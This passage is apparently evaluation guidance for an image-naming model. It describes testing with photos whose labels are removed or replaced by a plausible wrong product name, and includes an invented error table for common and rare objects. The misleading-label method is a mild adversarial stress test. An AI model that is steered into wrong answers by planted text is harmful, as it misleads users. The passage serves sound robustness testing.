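Testers can measure the effect of text with three versions of each photograph: the original with a legible label, a copy with the lettering painted out, and a copy with the name of a similar product pasted on. The pasted name should be plausible, since Lu and colleagues found that unrelated words do little harm. A control copy with the correct name pasted on in the same style would show whether the pasting itself causes errors. For each picture, the model should do the same naming task it will do in use.

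Test photographs should come from the intended users and go through the same resizing software as in the final system. The evaluator should report the worst result across distortions as well as the average. The test should also include products that are missing from the catalogue, and the evaluator should count false names separately from general names and refusals.

The results might look like this invented example, in which 30% of the objects are rare and the three text conditions are equally common for both groups:

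| Text in the picture | Share of pictures | Error, common objects | Error, rare objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legible and correct | 60% | 3% | 15% |
| Missing or illegible | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| Conflicting | 10% | 20% | 80% |

The overall error is 16.2%. A test with only legible, correct labels and 2% rare objects would have put it at 3.2%.

Each combination of misleading cues needs its own measurement, because the effects of individual cues don't simply add up. In a test with pictures of birds, Mohammad and Younis found that in 36% of cases, several cues together did at least 10 points less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

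In the table, rare objects without a legible label make up 9% of the pictures but account for 39% of the errors. Asking the user to turn the packet around might therefore prevent more errors than switching to a model with a slightly better average score.
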